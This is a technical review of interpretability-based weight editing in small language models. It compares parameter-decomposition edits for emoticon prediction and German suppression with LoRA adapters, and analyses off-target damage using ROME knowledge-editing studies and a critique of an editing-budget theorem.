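For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained two sets of conventional LoRA adapters to convergence on the same matrix, the layer 2 MLP down matrix. One set used 10 examples and the other used 947. Each example was a token on which component 2359 is causally important, together with the 20 tokens on either side.

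The training loss had two parts. At the central token, it was the cross-entropy for predicting "o" next. On the other tokens, it was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the adapted model's, multiplied by a penalty λ. For one example this is roughly

L = −ln q(o) + λ × (KL divergence on the 40 surrounding tokens),

where q(o) is the probability that the adapted model gives to "o" after the emoticon's eyes. With a small λ, training concentrates on producing "o". With a large one, it gives up some of that probability to keep the other predictions in place.

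The small training set has only 400 surrounding tokens for learning what to leave unchanged, while the large one has up to 37,880. Bushnaq and colleagues state in a footnote that the LoRA training loss is equivalent to both damage measures because of how they selected the data. This is clearly true of the surrounding measure, since the penalty applies to exactly that kind of token. It is less convincing for the global measure. Nearby tokens on which 2359 has no causal importance meet the definition of the global set, but they are an unusual sample of it because they all come from text with emoticons. The results also suggest that the two measures are not interchangeable.

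The account of the experiment omits the adapters' rank. A rank-one adapter would make a change of the same form as the manual edit, while a higher-rank adapter could read several directions and write several others. Without knowing the rank, we can't tell how much of LoRA's advantage came from better-chosen directions and how much from having more of them.

### Results

Each method can reach a higher probability of "o" with more damage elsewhere, so comparing them at a single strength would have been unfair to one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore varied α for the manual edit and λ for the adapters, and plotted the probability of "o" against each damage measure.

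As an invented example of this trade-off, suppose that the original model gives "o" a probability of 1 per cent after an emoticon's eyes, and that each unit of α adds 3 to its score. Ignoring every other effect of the edit, the probability is about 17 per cent at α = 1, 80 per cent at α = 2 and 99 per cent at α = 3. At an unrelated token where "o" also starts at 1 per cent but the read direction is only 5 per cent as active, the KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats at α = 1, 0.0005 at α = 2 and 0.0012 at α = 3. Raising α from 2 to 3 therefore adds much less to the target probability than raising it from 1 to 2, but it increases the divergence at the unrelated token by more than raising α from 0 to 2. The best α depends on how much of the target behaviour the editor is willing to give up.

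In the actual experiment, the ranking depended on the amount of training data and on where they measured the damage:

| Baseline | Damage near emoticons | Damage across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | LoRA better | LoRA not better |
| LoRA, 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The row for 10 examples is the most favourable to the manual edit. With ten passages, LoRA learned to write "o" and disturbed text similar to its training passages less than the manual edit did, but it did not keep that advantage on the rest of the dataset. This is probably because many read directions can separate the eyes from the surrounding words in ten passages, and some of them also respond to things the training never penalised, such as colons in code. The read direction of 2359 came from a decomposition trained on far more varied text, including much that was missing from the ten passages.

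With 947 examples this advantage disappeared. The added examples all still came from text around emoticons, so more variety in that text was enough for LoRA to do better across the whole dataset.

In its summary, Goodfire describes the manual edit's off-target effects as "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges that a performance gap remains. This is generous, since the edit lost three of the four comparisons, though it may be fair about the size of the effects because the edit could have lost by small margins. The comparison with the larger training set matters most for a task like this, where examples were easy to collect.

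Bushnaq and colleagues also published sample passages with each token shaded by its KL divergence from the original model and underlined by the probability of "o". The passages show the manual edit at α = 3 beside a LoRA trained on 947 examples. These displays usefully supplement the averages by showing whether the damage is spread thinly across many tokens or concentrated on a few. But a selection of passages can't establish how often either pattern occurs.

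### How far the result can be trusted

Bushnaq and colleagues call the work very preliminary and say they cherry-picked the task. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a small number of subcomponents related only to predicting them. Many other behaviours would be less convenient to edit. For example, the subcomponents that helped the model close an angle bracket were part of a much larger computation, so replacing what one of them writes might have a less predictable effect. The experiment shows that a clean edit is possible when the decomposition yields a suitable subcomponent, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

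The experiment also covers only one edit to one subcomponent, with one target token. Similar trade-offs from the same procedure on the other five candidates would have made it less likely that the result depended on a lucky choice. Repeating the experiment with a decomposition from a different random seed would be a harder test, since individual subcomponents vary a good deal between runs.

The manual edit was the first interpretable technique the researchers tried, and nobody had optimised its write vector for either damage measure. LoRA, by contrast, adjusts its weights to reduce a stated loss. A better write vector, with the same read direction, might well close some of the gap.

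They point to one specific weakness in their choice of the unembedding direction. It is the natural direction to write just before the model scores the tokens, but the edit is in layer 2, and layer 3 comes between it and the output. The added vector travels along the residual stream to the final scores, as intended, but it also enters layer 3's attention and MLP, which may respond in ways that change other predictions. If the model uses one matrix for embedding and scoring, as the parameter counts imply, the same vector also marks a position as containing the token "o". Layer 3 might then partly treat the colon as an "o", though nobody has reported a test of this.

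Their suggested remedy is to look for a direction that still points strongly towards "o" but affects the computations of layer 3 as little as possible. In principle this is a small calculation. Choose a set of directions that layer 3 reads and that the edit ought to avoid, and let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the space they span. Then

u* = û − Pû

is at right angles to all of them, and its dot product with û is 1 − ‖Pû‖². If ‖Pû‖² is 0.36, the dot product is 0.64, and the editor has to make α about 1.56 times as large to get the same direct push towards "o".

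Choosing the set is difficult. The up matrix of layer 3 alone has 3,072 rows in a space of 768 dimensions, so its rows almost certainly span the entire space, and avoiding all of them would leave no direction to write in. An editor would have to decide which directions matter on the relevant texts, and a decomposition might help. Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as future work, edits that take the geometry of the other parameter components into account.

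They also propose a hybrid with LoRA, in which training learns a low-rank change but must use the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents. For the emoticon edit, one version would keep the read direction v fixed and train only the 768 numbers of the new write vector, using the same loss as the LoRA baselines. If the trained write vector matched LoRA, v would be good enough, and the manual edit would have fallen short because the simple rule for choosing −αû gave the wrong vector. If it still did worse than a rank-one LoRA, the main cause would be that v responds to the wrong inputs.

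For now, they see some promise in VPD for edits where correctly labelled training data is hard to obtain, or where someone wants to understand the edit. The emoticon task supports the second use better, because one can describe the manual change in a sentence (where the model detects the eyes of an emoticon, write "o"), while the adapter's learned directions come with no such description. The task doesn't test the first use, because all 947 training examples were selected using 2359 and had the same label, so labelled data was easy to obtain.

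## Rescaling one component: the German-language experiment

In June 2026 Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the VPD paper, posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong that comes closer to testing the case where data is scarce. He tried to make the same 67-million-parameter model unable to predict German, using as few German tokens as possible and harming its English as little as possible. The emoticon edit had replaced what a subcomponent writes, but this edit kept every read and write direction fixed and trained only the size and sign of existing subcomponents, down to a single number in the final version.

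Bushnaq presents the work as an early exploration, and it has not been peer reviewed. He did it for a hackathon meant to get more people at Goodfire using Silico, the company's software. AI agents ran all the experiments, and instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the detailed design and documentation. The decomposition code is public but the fine-tuning code is not, so checking the results would require rebuilding the experiment from its description.

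### Training only the scale factors

The method uses the decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues had already published and gives each chosen subcomponent a multiplier m, which starts at 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the multipliers, so each weight matrix changes by the sum of (m − 1)u vᵀ over its chosen subcomponents.

These multipliers play the same role as the masks in VPD's training, except that each multiplier has the same value at every position of every text and can fall outside the masks' range of 0 to 1.

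Under this restriction, the model can't learn anything new. Bushnaq argues that this is acceptable because many people suspect that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens abilities the model already has, which is all his method does. The method should need very little data because it has so few numbers to fit. An editor can also read the labels of the chosen subcomponents to guess how the edit will affect the model's behavior on untested text.

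### Driving German to chance

Bushnaq picked German because it seemed to be the model's best language after English, though he adds that a model this small is bad at almost everything. The training text came from Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The budgets ranged from 2 to 2,048 German tokens, with unlimited English. Each setting had nine runs with different random seeds and stretches of German text.

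The loss was roughly

L = −min(H, ln 50,277) + λ × (KL divergence on English text),

where H is the cross-entropy on the German training tokens and λ sets how strongly the training protects English. Minimising L pushes H up until it reaches the cap.

The cap on the German loss is 10.83 nats (ln 50,277), the cross-entropy of a model that guesses uniformly among all 50,277 tokens. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one in a billion, for example, would score 20.7 nats. Without the cap, the optimiser could therefore keep worsening the model's English predictions to make its German predictions even worse.

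A model that had never seen German but knew how common each token is would have a loss below the chance level of 10.83 nats, if only because German text contains commas and full stops. To raise the loss to chance, the edit therefore has to move probability away from the correct tokens. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't imply that the edited model gives every token equal probability. A model with a loss of 2 nats on half the tokens and 19.66 on the other half would also average 10.83.

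Bushnaq then measured cross-entropy on text that no run had trained on. For German, French, Spanish and Italian, he used Europarl passages with matching content, so differences between languages can't come from the subject matter. He took the English text from the Pile, not Europarl, which shows whether the protection extends beyond parliamentary speeches. He aimed to keep the damage on this English text below about 0.1 nats. He also tested the models on computer code.

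The baselines were LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices, trained with the same loss. They had about 55,000 trainable parameters at rank 1 and about 221,000 at rank 4. Bushnaq tuned the learning rate, and for LoRA the scaling constant, separately for each method and budget on another portion of Europarl, choosing the setting that damaged German most while keeping English acceptable. This tuning required additional German text, but the budgets count only the training tokens, so nobody could repeat the smallest runs of either method with only two or four tokens of German.

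### Sixteen subcomponents and a mistake in the instructions

The first attempt was to train the multipliers of 16 subcomponents that a ranking had identified as related to German. Eleven are in the last layer, three in the first and two in the third. At small budgets, this edit reduced performance on German to chance with less damage to English than the rank-1 LoRA. As the budget grew, LoRA matched and eventually outperformed it.

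Bushnaq had also told the agent to preserve English, when he should have asked it to preserve everything except German. The agent built a protective dataset containing only English, and he didn't notice the mistake until much later. The mistake turned out to be useful because neither method was set up to preserve French, Spanish or Italian, so their scores on those languages show how each method affects abilities the editor forgot to mention.

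In runs with 2,048 German tokens, the 16-subcomponent edit and the rank-1 LoRA each reduced performance on German to chance and kept the Europarl English intact, but they often severely damaged performance on the other three languages. The LoRA sometimes did heavy damage to English from the Pile as well, though it did well on the English it had trained on.

Both methods spared code, which is odd because the protective text contained none. The subcomponent edit may have spared it because code isn't a foreign language in the sense those subcomponents track. Bushnaq is less sure why LoRA spared code, but he guesses that the original model gives some probability to code even after ordinary English. The KL penalty compares whole distributions, so it would then protect those unlikely continuations along with the likely ones. He says the same effect may have protected code in the subcomponent edit.

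The labels of the 16 components showed the reason for the damage to other languages. Thirteen described foreign or non-English text in general, and another mentioned German alongside Swedish and Finnish. Only one named German alone, so Bushnaq dropped the other 15 components and trained just that one.

He also briefly tried choosing subcomponents without labels, by penalising every multiplier that moved away from 1 so that training would select only a few. It seemed to work, but he didn't follow it up.

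### One number, two solutions

The remaining subcomponent, h.3.attn.v_proj:513, is number 513 in the value matrix of layer 3, the model's last layer. Attention carries the subcomponent's output to later positions, where it presumably marks the text as German and raises the scores of German tokens.

Training the component's multiplier on about 4 German tokens reduced the model's performance on German to chance and raised the loss on English by less than 0.10 nats. The rank-1 and rank-4 LoRAs both needed 32 tokens to do as well. The small number of tokens is less surprising given that the component already had its read and write directions, so training only had to determine the multiplier's sign and size.

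In some runs the multiplier m went negative, which flips the sign of the subcomponent, and in the rest it became very large. This is probably because the original training had left m = 1 close to the best value for predicting German, so moving m in either direction makes German predictions worse. With only a handful of tokens, the direction of the first steps may depend on chance.

Flipping did less damage to English than amplifying did. Bushnaq's explanation is that it's better to suppress German where it appears than to amplify it until something breaks. An invented example shows why the two differ. Suppose that at some position in a German text, three words would have equal scores without the subcomponent, which adds 2 to the correct word's score, 2.5 to another German word's and nothing to an English word's. Multiplying the subcomponent by m changes these additions to 2m, 2.5m and 0.

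At m = −5.4, the English word gets nearly all the probability, and the cross-entropy is about 10.8 nats. A positive m raises the scores of both German words, and it increases the loss only because the incorrect one's score exceeds the correct one's by 0.5m. Reaching the same loss therefore requires m = 21.7. The edit changes the subcomponent's output everywhere in proportion to |m − 1|, which is 6.4 for the flip and 20.7 for the amplification. If the subcomponent responds weakly to some English text, amplifying it shifts the scores there more than three times as much as flipping it does.

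The negative values of m also suggest that deleting the subcomponent (m = 0) wouldn't have been enough to bring German to chance. The English penalty pulls m towards 1, and the cap removes any reward for pushing German past chance. If German had already been at chance at m = 0, nothing in the training objective would have pushed m below 0.

### What happened to the other languages

Flipping the one subcomponent barely changed the model's performance on French and Spanish, although nothing in the training protected it. The table compares the edits in runs with 2,048 German tokens. For each method, Bushnaq chose the values of λ that least harmed performance on the English training text while still reducing performance on German to chance fairly consistently.

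| Edit | Numbers trained | French and Spanish | Italian | English from the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, flipped | 1 | Almost untouched | Damaged | No significant damage |
| 16 subcomponents | 16 | Often wrecked | Often wrecked | No heavy damage |
| Rank-1 LoRA, layer 3 value matrix only | 1,536 | Large damage | Large damage | Small but noticeable damage |
| Rank-1 LoRA, all 24 matrices | 55,296 | Often wrecked | Often wrecked | Sometimes heavy damage |

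The rank-4 LoRA harmed the other languages less than the rank-1 version on all 24 matrices, but it still harmed them considerably. Bushnaq was surprised that the higher rank helped at all and offers no explanation.

Italian is the exception in the first row. Bushnaq suspected that the label was wrong and asked Claude to investigate. Claude confirmed that the subcomponent isn't purely German, and Bushnaq's own brief look at some of the activating passages seemed to support this. The label had led to a much better edit than the ranking had, but someone relying on it wouldn't have expected the edit to damage Italian. A language model had written the label from a small set of passages. Measuring the subcomponent's activation on Italian text directly would have been safer.

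The LoRA confined to the layer 3 value matrix is the most informative baseline, since it tests whether the single-number edit did well simply because it changed only one well-chosen matrix. Confining LoRA to that matrix reduced the number of German tokens it needed, but it still needed more than the single multiplier and still did large damage to French, Spanish and Italian. The adapter could have learned exactly the same edit, because the weight change (m − 1)u vᵀ is a rank-one change to this matrix. But it was trained only to damage German and protect English, and a read direction that responds to any foreign language does this just as well as one that responds mainly to German.

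The subcomponent contributed a distinction that the training data didn't contain. An editor who remembered the other languages could have added it by including French, Spanish and Italian text in the penalty, and LoRA might then have spared them too. Bushnaq reports no such run. His result is evidence that component edits have an advantage when the editor has overlooked something, but it leaves open how they would compare with a LoRA trained with those languages in the penalty.

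Each evaluation text was also in a single language. Because attention carries the subcomponent's output to later tokens, the model could become worse at predicting an English sentence that follows a German quotation, even if it predicts English on its own as well as before. Bushnaq's measurements wouldn't detect this.

### German text already spent, and the question of sparse autoencoders

Bushnaq says the comparison is "in a sense" cheating. The decomposition had already processed plenty of German, and the subcomponent's label came from passages on which it was active. The four-token figure covers only the last step. LoRA started without any of this and had to learn its directions within its training budget.

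A reader asked in the comments whether the same thing would have happened with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An SAE is also trained on a great deal of German, and its features can be labeled too. The reader expected VPD to do better but wanted to know by how much, in order to judge how impressive the German result is.

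Bushnaq replied that the test wouldn't be easy to set up, because an SAE's directions describe activations, not weights. One could build a rank-one LoRA with one of its two vectors fixed to an SAE direction, but training would still adjust every number in the other vector. Another option is to run the SAE inside the model and send gradients through it, but those gradients would probably differ a lot from the model's own, since SAEs learn to reproduce activations, not gradients. He also considered steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, though he said he had never done it. The vector would be added even when the input contains no German, so it might slightly disturb all other text.

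These are good reasons why an SAE can't easily supply the same weight edit, but he doesn't address a closer counterpart in his reply. One can leave the SAE attached while the model runs and multiply a single feature's activation by a chosen number. Like a subcomponent, the feature responds only to some inputs, so the change is largely confined to them.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a similar test on Google's Gemma 3 models. Switching off one feature specific to French suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a test of general reasoning. Parameter decomposition is therefore not the only method that can target one language through one learned part. Because the two experiments used different models and measures, their results can't be used to determine whether features or weight components are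 more precise.

Researchers who tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by scaling SAE features also needed a negative multiplier, because setting the features to zero was ineffective. Scaling several features at once covered more topics, but its side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method for unlearning.

The French result also affects what it means to remove German. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* concludes that interventions on sparse autoencoder features change what a model tends to say rather than what it knows, and raises the possibility that fine-tuning works the same way. Bushnaq measured only how well the model predicts German text, which can't show whether his edit changed the model's knowledge or only its tendencies. Tests of comprehension or translation are poorly suited to a model that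 struggles to write coherent English. His edit left every other German-related part of the weights in place, and setting the one multiplier back to 1 would undo it.

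## Why a local edit changes other behaviour

The emoticon and German edits each changed a single component, and both still shifted predictions on text that had nothing to do with the goal. Most of the explanation is one line of algebra. If an editor replaces a component's write direction u with u′, the output of the edited matrix changes, for every input x, by

W′x − Wx = (u′ − u)(v·x).

Rescaling the component by m is the special case u′ = mu. The formula applies to every input x, with no threshold below which the change disappears. An input with a twentieth of the target's read activation gets a twentieth of the change, in the same direction. The nonlinear function in an MLP can't filter out the change, because it acts on the neurons before the down matrix does.

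The edit affects every input except those at exactly right angles to v, which are rare. In the Goodfire model, 3,072 neurons feed the down matrix, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.018. In the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.036.

### A worked example

Suppose an edit makes a component write αû, where û is the unembedding direction of "o" and α = 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the unembedding vector has length one, that the old write direction had no effect on the prediction, and that later layers don't alter the edit's effect. The read activation v·x is 2 at the target and 0.1 at an unrelated token. Before the edit, the model gives "o" a probability of 0.01 in both places.

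The edit raises the score of "o" by s = α(v·x), which is 6 on target and 0.3 off target. If "o" had probability p before the edit, the softmax gives it

q = p eˢ / (1 − p + p eˢ)

afterwards. All the other tokens shrink by the same factor, so the KL divergence has a simple form:

KL = ln(1 − p + p eˢ) − ps ≈ ½ p(1 − p)s² when s is small.

| α | "o" on target | "o" off target | Off-target KL (nats) |
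|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.0135 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 0.9994 | 0.0181 | 0.0022 |

The damage grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, α. Doubling α multiplies the damage by about 4.4 here. The damage also grows with the square of v·x, so halving a stray activation removes about three quarters of the damage.

The sign of the overlap hardly matters. At v·x = −0.1, the edit lowers the probability of "o" to 0.0074 and raises the expected loss by about 0.0004 nats. Positive and negative overlaps therefore don't offset each other, and an edit may still do damage even if its read direction has an average overlap of zero with ordinary text.

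The off-target effect depends a good deal on the starting probability. If "o" had started at a probability of 0.3 at the unrelated token, the same logit increase of 0.3 would have produced a KL divergence of 0.0098 nats, twenty times as large. An edit that writes a common word therefore tends to do more harm than one that writes a rare token.

Small divergences on unrelated tokens also add up, because these tokens far outnumber targets. At α = 3, the edit causes a divergence of 1.55 nats on a target token. If one token in 10,000 is a target and every other token has a read activation of 0.1, the off-target divergence totals about 4.9 nats per target token, about three times the intended change.

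### Four causes of off-target change

The example isolates one cause, **overlapping read directions**. Superposition causes faint activations, but they do little harm in the original model because they were present when training adjusted u and everything that reads its output. When an editor replaces u with u′, the faint activations remain, but the model has not been trained with u′ in place.

The edit also changes the input to later layers. If a later component has read direction v₂, its activation changes by (v₂·(u′ − u))(v·x), and the component passes the change on in a new direction. With the numbers above and v₂·û = 0.2, its activation on the target input shifts by 1.2. The rescaling of the residual stream has a broader effect. If the stream has length 10 and the edit adds 6 at right angles to it, the length becomes 11.7, and the next rescaling shrinks everything else by about 14 per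 cent. Attention can then carry these changes to later positions, so a prediction can shift even at a token where v·x is zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a case of this dependence while tracing how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". When they removed all but one of the layer 3 attention output subcomponents their analysis had picked out, the probability of ">" fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations, on which many later parts depend. Someone looking for bracket-related components to edit would have little reason to worry about it.

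Such effects are hard to predict. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to map the connections between subcomponents, but they warn that gradients can understate the effect of deleting a subcomponent. This happens, for example, when the signal passes through an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

The third cause is **a component that serves two computations**, depending on the sign of v·x. Let v₁ detect one context and v₂ another, and suppose the model writes u in the first and −u in the second. The two parts add up to

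u v₁ᵀ − u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ,

which is still a rank-one matrix, so a decomposition can easily leave them merged. Bushnaq and colleagues point to a toy network in which 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of width 21. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, and the sum of each group is again rank-one.

Editing a merged component does much more damage than editing one with a faint overlap, because the unwanted activation is as strong as the wanted one. With v·x = −2 in the second context, the edit at α = 3 lowers the score of "o" by 6. If "o" had a probability of 0.01 there before the edit, the damage is 0.05 nats, a hundred times the damage from the faint overlap. If its probability was 0.5, the damage is 2.3 nats. The edit also removes whatever the component contributed in the second context. No choice of u′ avoids the problem, so the editor has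 to separate v₁ from v₂ and change the weights by (u′ − u)v₁ᵀ alone.

**Sibling components** cause damage indirectly. They continue to support the old behaviour after one component is edited, so a larger edit is needed to change it. For example, deleting the two MLP subcomponents that contribute most directly to ">" one at a time lowered the log-odds of that prediction, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.86 and 1.32, and deleting both lowered them by 3.22. The individual drops add up to 3.18, close to the joint drop, so each subcomponent contributes about as much when the other is gone.

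Suppose "o" and ")" would have equal scores without the six emoticon subcomponents, each of which adds 1 to the score of ")". The editor wants "o" to lead by 2. Replacing one subcomponent leaves five in place, so the new write direction has to add 7. If the editor also deleted the other five, it would only have to add 2. By the square law, adding 7 instead of 2 does about 12 times as much off-target damage, although the five deletions would have side effects of their own.

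Sharing the push among all six might do less damage. If their stray activations are independent, they partly cancel, and the damage could fall to about a sixth, but sharing doesn't help if all six respond to the same stray inputs.

### Why zero causal importance does not make an edit safe

Editing a component may still change other behaviour even if its causal importance is zero everywhere except on the target. A correct score of zero means only that the model's predictions tolerate masks m between 0 and 1, which change the matrix's output by (m − 1)u(v·x). These changes form a line segment from no change to −u(v·x), which is full deletion.

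Replacing u changes the output by (u′ − u)(v·x), which lies off the segment unless u′ is a shrunken copy of u. A negative multiplier moves the output along the same line, but past the point reached by deletion. At m = −5 the output moves six times as far as it does under deletion. If deletion has an effect of 0.001 nats at some token, then by the square law the effect at m = −5 would be about 0.036 nats, assuming the later layers respond smoothly. The flipped multipliers in the German experiment fall in this untested region.

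The risk of off-target effects is greatest where a component activates strongly but the rest of the network ignores what it writes. Suppose a component writes in the direction u = (0, 1), scaled by its activation v·x, and the later layers ignore the second coordinate. At a token where v·x = 2, deleting the component changes nothing, so its causal importance there is zero. Now let (1, 0) be the direction for "o", and replace u with (3, 0). The logit of "o" rises by 6, and its probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.80. Causal importance was measured with the old write direction, so it doesn't show whether the later layers will ignore the new one.

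### ROME and the overlap between stored facts

Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model, gives evidence about overlap in larger models. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats an MLP down matrix W as a memory. The pattern of neuron activity at the last token of a subject's name acts as a key k, and the output Wk contains what the model retrieves about the subject. To change a fact, an edit sets a new output y for one key kₑ and computes the matrix Ŵ that maps kₑ to y while disturbing the other stored key-output pairs as little as possible.

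Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work through the solution. Let the columns of K be the stored keys, let the columns of V be their outputs, and let C = KKᵀ. If W is already the best least-squares fit, then WC = VKᵀ. The requirement Ŵkₑ = y adds one term, so that ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, with Λ = (y − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

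This adds a rank-one component with write direction Λ and read direction C⁻¹kₑ. ROME calculates the read direction separately for each fact, but the side effect has the same form as in a component edit. For any other key kⱼ, the output changes by

(y − Wkₑ) × overlap, where overlap = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

An overlap of 1 means that the second fact receives the whole edit, and an overlap of 0 means that it receives none.

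The matrix C⁻¹ makes the read direction more selective by discounting directions common in ordinary text. Suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that most activity lies along the first coordinate. Let kₑ = (5, 2) and kⱼ = (5, 0). If the edit read along kₑ, the overlap would be 25/29, or 0.86. ROME instead reads along C⁻¹kₑ = (0.05, 2), which reduces the overlap to 0.25/4.25, or 0.06.

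Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took 128 facts that all the models completed correctly, extracted the keys at every layer, and estimated C from Wikipedia text. Every layer of every model had non-zero overlaps between different facts. Most were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. Within a model family, the distribution of overlaps tended to have a sharper peak at zero in larger models.

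They conclude that models would store facts at exact right angles if they had enough capacity. But the angles are probably close to right angles partly for an automatic reason. Multiplying by C⁻¹ amounts to measuring angles after rescaling the space so that ordinary text spreads evenly over all directions, and in thousands of dimensions most pairs of such vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. The heavy tails are more informative because they show which facts an edit would affect.

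Hu and colleagues' best-known pair is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. The overlap between the two ranges from 0.87 to 1.00 in layer 0 of three GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They therefore expect that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also have an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, even though different companies make them.

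The keys in such pairs seem to overlap because the names end the same way, rather than because the facts are closely related, which is their explanation. Each key comes from the last token of the name, and at the first layer that token's representation contains little or no information from the words before it. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both end in "ovsky", and the two operating systems end in ".1". Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, another pair with an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, both end in "baud". GPT-J also runs each layer's MLP in parallel with its attention, so in layer 0 the key depends only on the current token, and two names with the same last token must have identical keys.

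This makes the pair weak evidence about how models organise knowledge, but it still illustrates the danger well. Any edit in that layer meant for either Mayakovsky or Bukovsky will affect both, whatever it writes. Hu and colleagues accept that the overlapping pairs change from layer to layer, so editors have to measure the overlap in the layer they plan to edit.

### Which facts cause damage and which suffer it

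Overlap in one matrix shows where an edit acts, but not whether the model's answers change. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested the answers directly, using models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five names, and wrote every fact as three tokens (subject, relation, object). They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers until the models recalled about 99 per cent of the facts, then applied ROME to the first MLP.

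The experiments used two sets of facts. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few hub entities had many links and most had few, as in much real-world knowledge. For each edit, the experiments measured the push σ(v·k), where k is the input to the edited matrix, v is the unit-length read direction and σ is the singular value of the weight change.

| Facts | Layers | Push, same subject | Push, same relation | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept |
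|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 57% | >99% |
| Even links | 12 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 40% | >99% |
| Even links | 24 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 36% | 99% |
| Hubs | 6 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 48% | >99% |
| Hubs | 12 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 25% | >99% |
| Hubs | 24 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 17% | >99% |

The edits did most of their damage to other facts about the same subject. This fits the algebra, because the edited matrix's input key depends mainly on the subject. The figures from Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the size of the push can't fully explain the damage, although they present it as the mechanism. In the 24-layer model with hubs, facts that shared only the relation received 80 per cent as much push as facts that shared the subject. Almost all the facts that shared only the relation survived, while five in six of those that shared the subject did not. The later layers must respond very differently to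 a similar push in the two cases.

Editing a hub, a subject with many links, did more harm. In the models with hubs, the rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94. In the models where links were spread evenly, it was about 0.3. The correlation arises partly because an edit can damage other facts about its subject, and a hub has more of them, so it doesn't show that each fact about a hub is more fragile.

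Edits that moved the subject's internal representation further tended to do more damage in the two smaller models with hubs (correlations of 0.64 and 0.71), but not in the 24-layer model (−0.05).

Takahashi and colleagues also compared the facts about the same subject that an edit damaged with those it left intact. In all six models, the damaged facts involved relations more similar to the edited relation. Their objects also tended to lie in more crowded regions of the model's representation space, but the difference was often tiny, and in one model it was reversed.

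A third measure is the distance a fact's final representation moved, divided by the distance the subject's representation moved at the edited layer. This ratio was higher for damaged facts in every model, which is nearly true by definition, since an answer is more likely to change if its final representation has moved further. The ratio's increase with depth is more informative. It was between 1.1 and 1.6 in models with 6 layers, and between 3.2 and 4.3 in models with 24. The extra layers amplify the disturbance, which may explain why the deeper models kept fewer of the same-subject facts.

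Takahashi and colleagues note that real names usually span several tokens and take their meaning from context, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry over to ordinary language models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* reports related damage in another synthetic study, where editing one fact distorted the representations of other entities, including structure the model used to infer unseen facts. The study also shows why an edit should change some other answers. If an edit gives someone a different parent, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too, or they will be inconsistent.

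### The editing budget

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, tries to turn this interference into a fixed limit. The theorem concerns a model that stores n features with keys wᵢ in d dimensions, where n is greater than d. It assumes that the overlap between any two keys is at most c/√d, and that the squared overlaps of one key with all the others add up to at most c²n/d. Under those assumptions, it states that any edit that gives one feature exactly the new output y must disturb the others by an average of at least

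(c/√d)(1 − d/n)‖y − Wwᵢ‖.

From this, Guo derives the number of edits a model can take before the total disturbance passes a tolerance τ:

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − d/n)),

where η is the typical size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B, the thesis uses d = 4,096, n/d = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives a budget of about 13 edits. Moving τ between 0.05 and 0.15 moves the budget between 6 and 19.

The theorem's basic idea is sound. If the edited key is a weighted sum of other keys, an edit that leaves all their outputs unchanged must leave its own output unchanged too, so an exact edit can't be perfectly local. The theorem's figure of 0.9 per cent for the average disturbance is also plausible when the keys spread evenly over all directions. ROME's formula then gives a root-mean-square disturbance of √((1 − d/n)/d) times the size of the edit, which is 1.1 per cent for Llama-2 7B.

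However, the theorem as stated doesn't follow from its assumptions. The assumptions make c/√d an upper bound on the overlaps, but the proof uses it as a lower bound. Suppose one feature has a dimension to itself and all the others share the remaining d − 1. This arrangement can satisfy both assumptions, yet an editor can change that one feature without changing any other.

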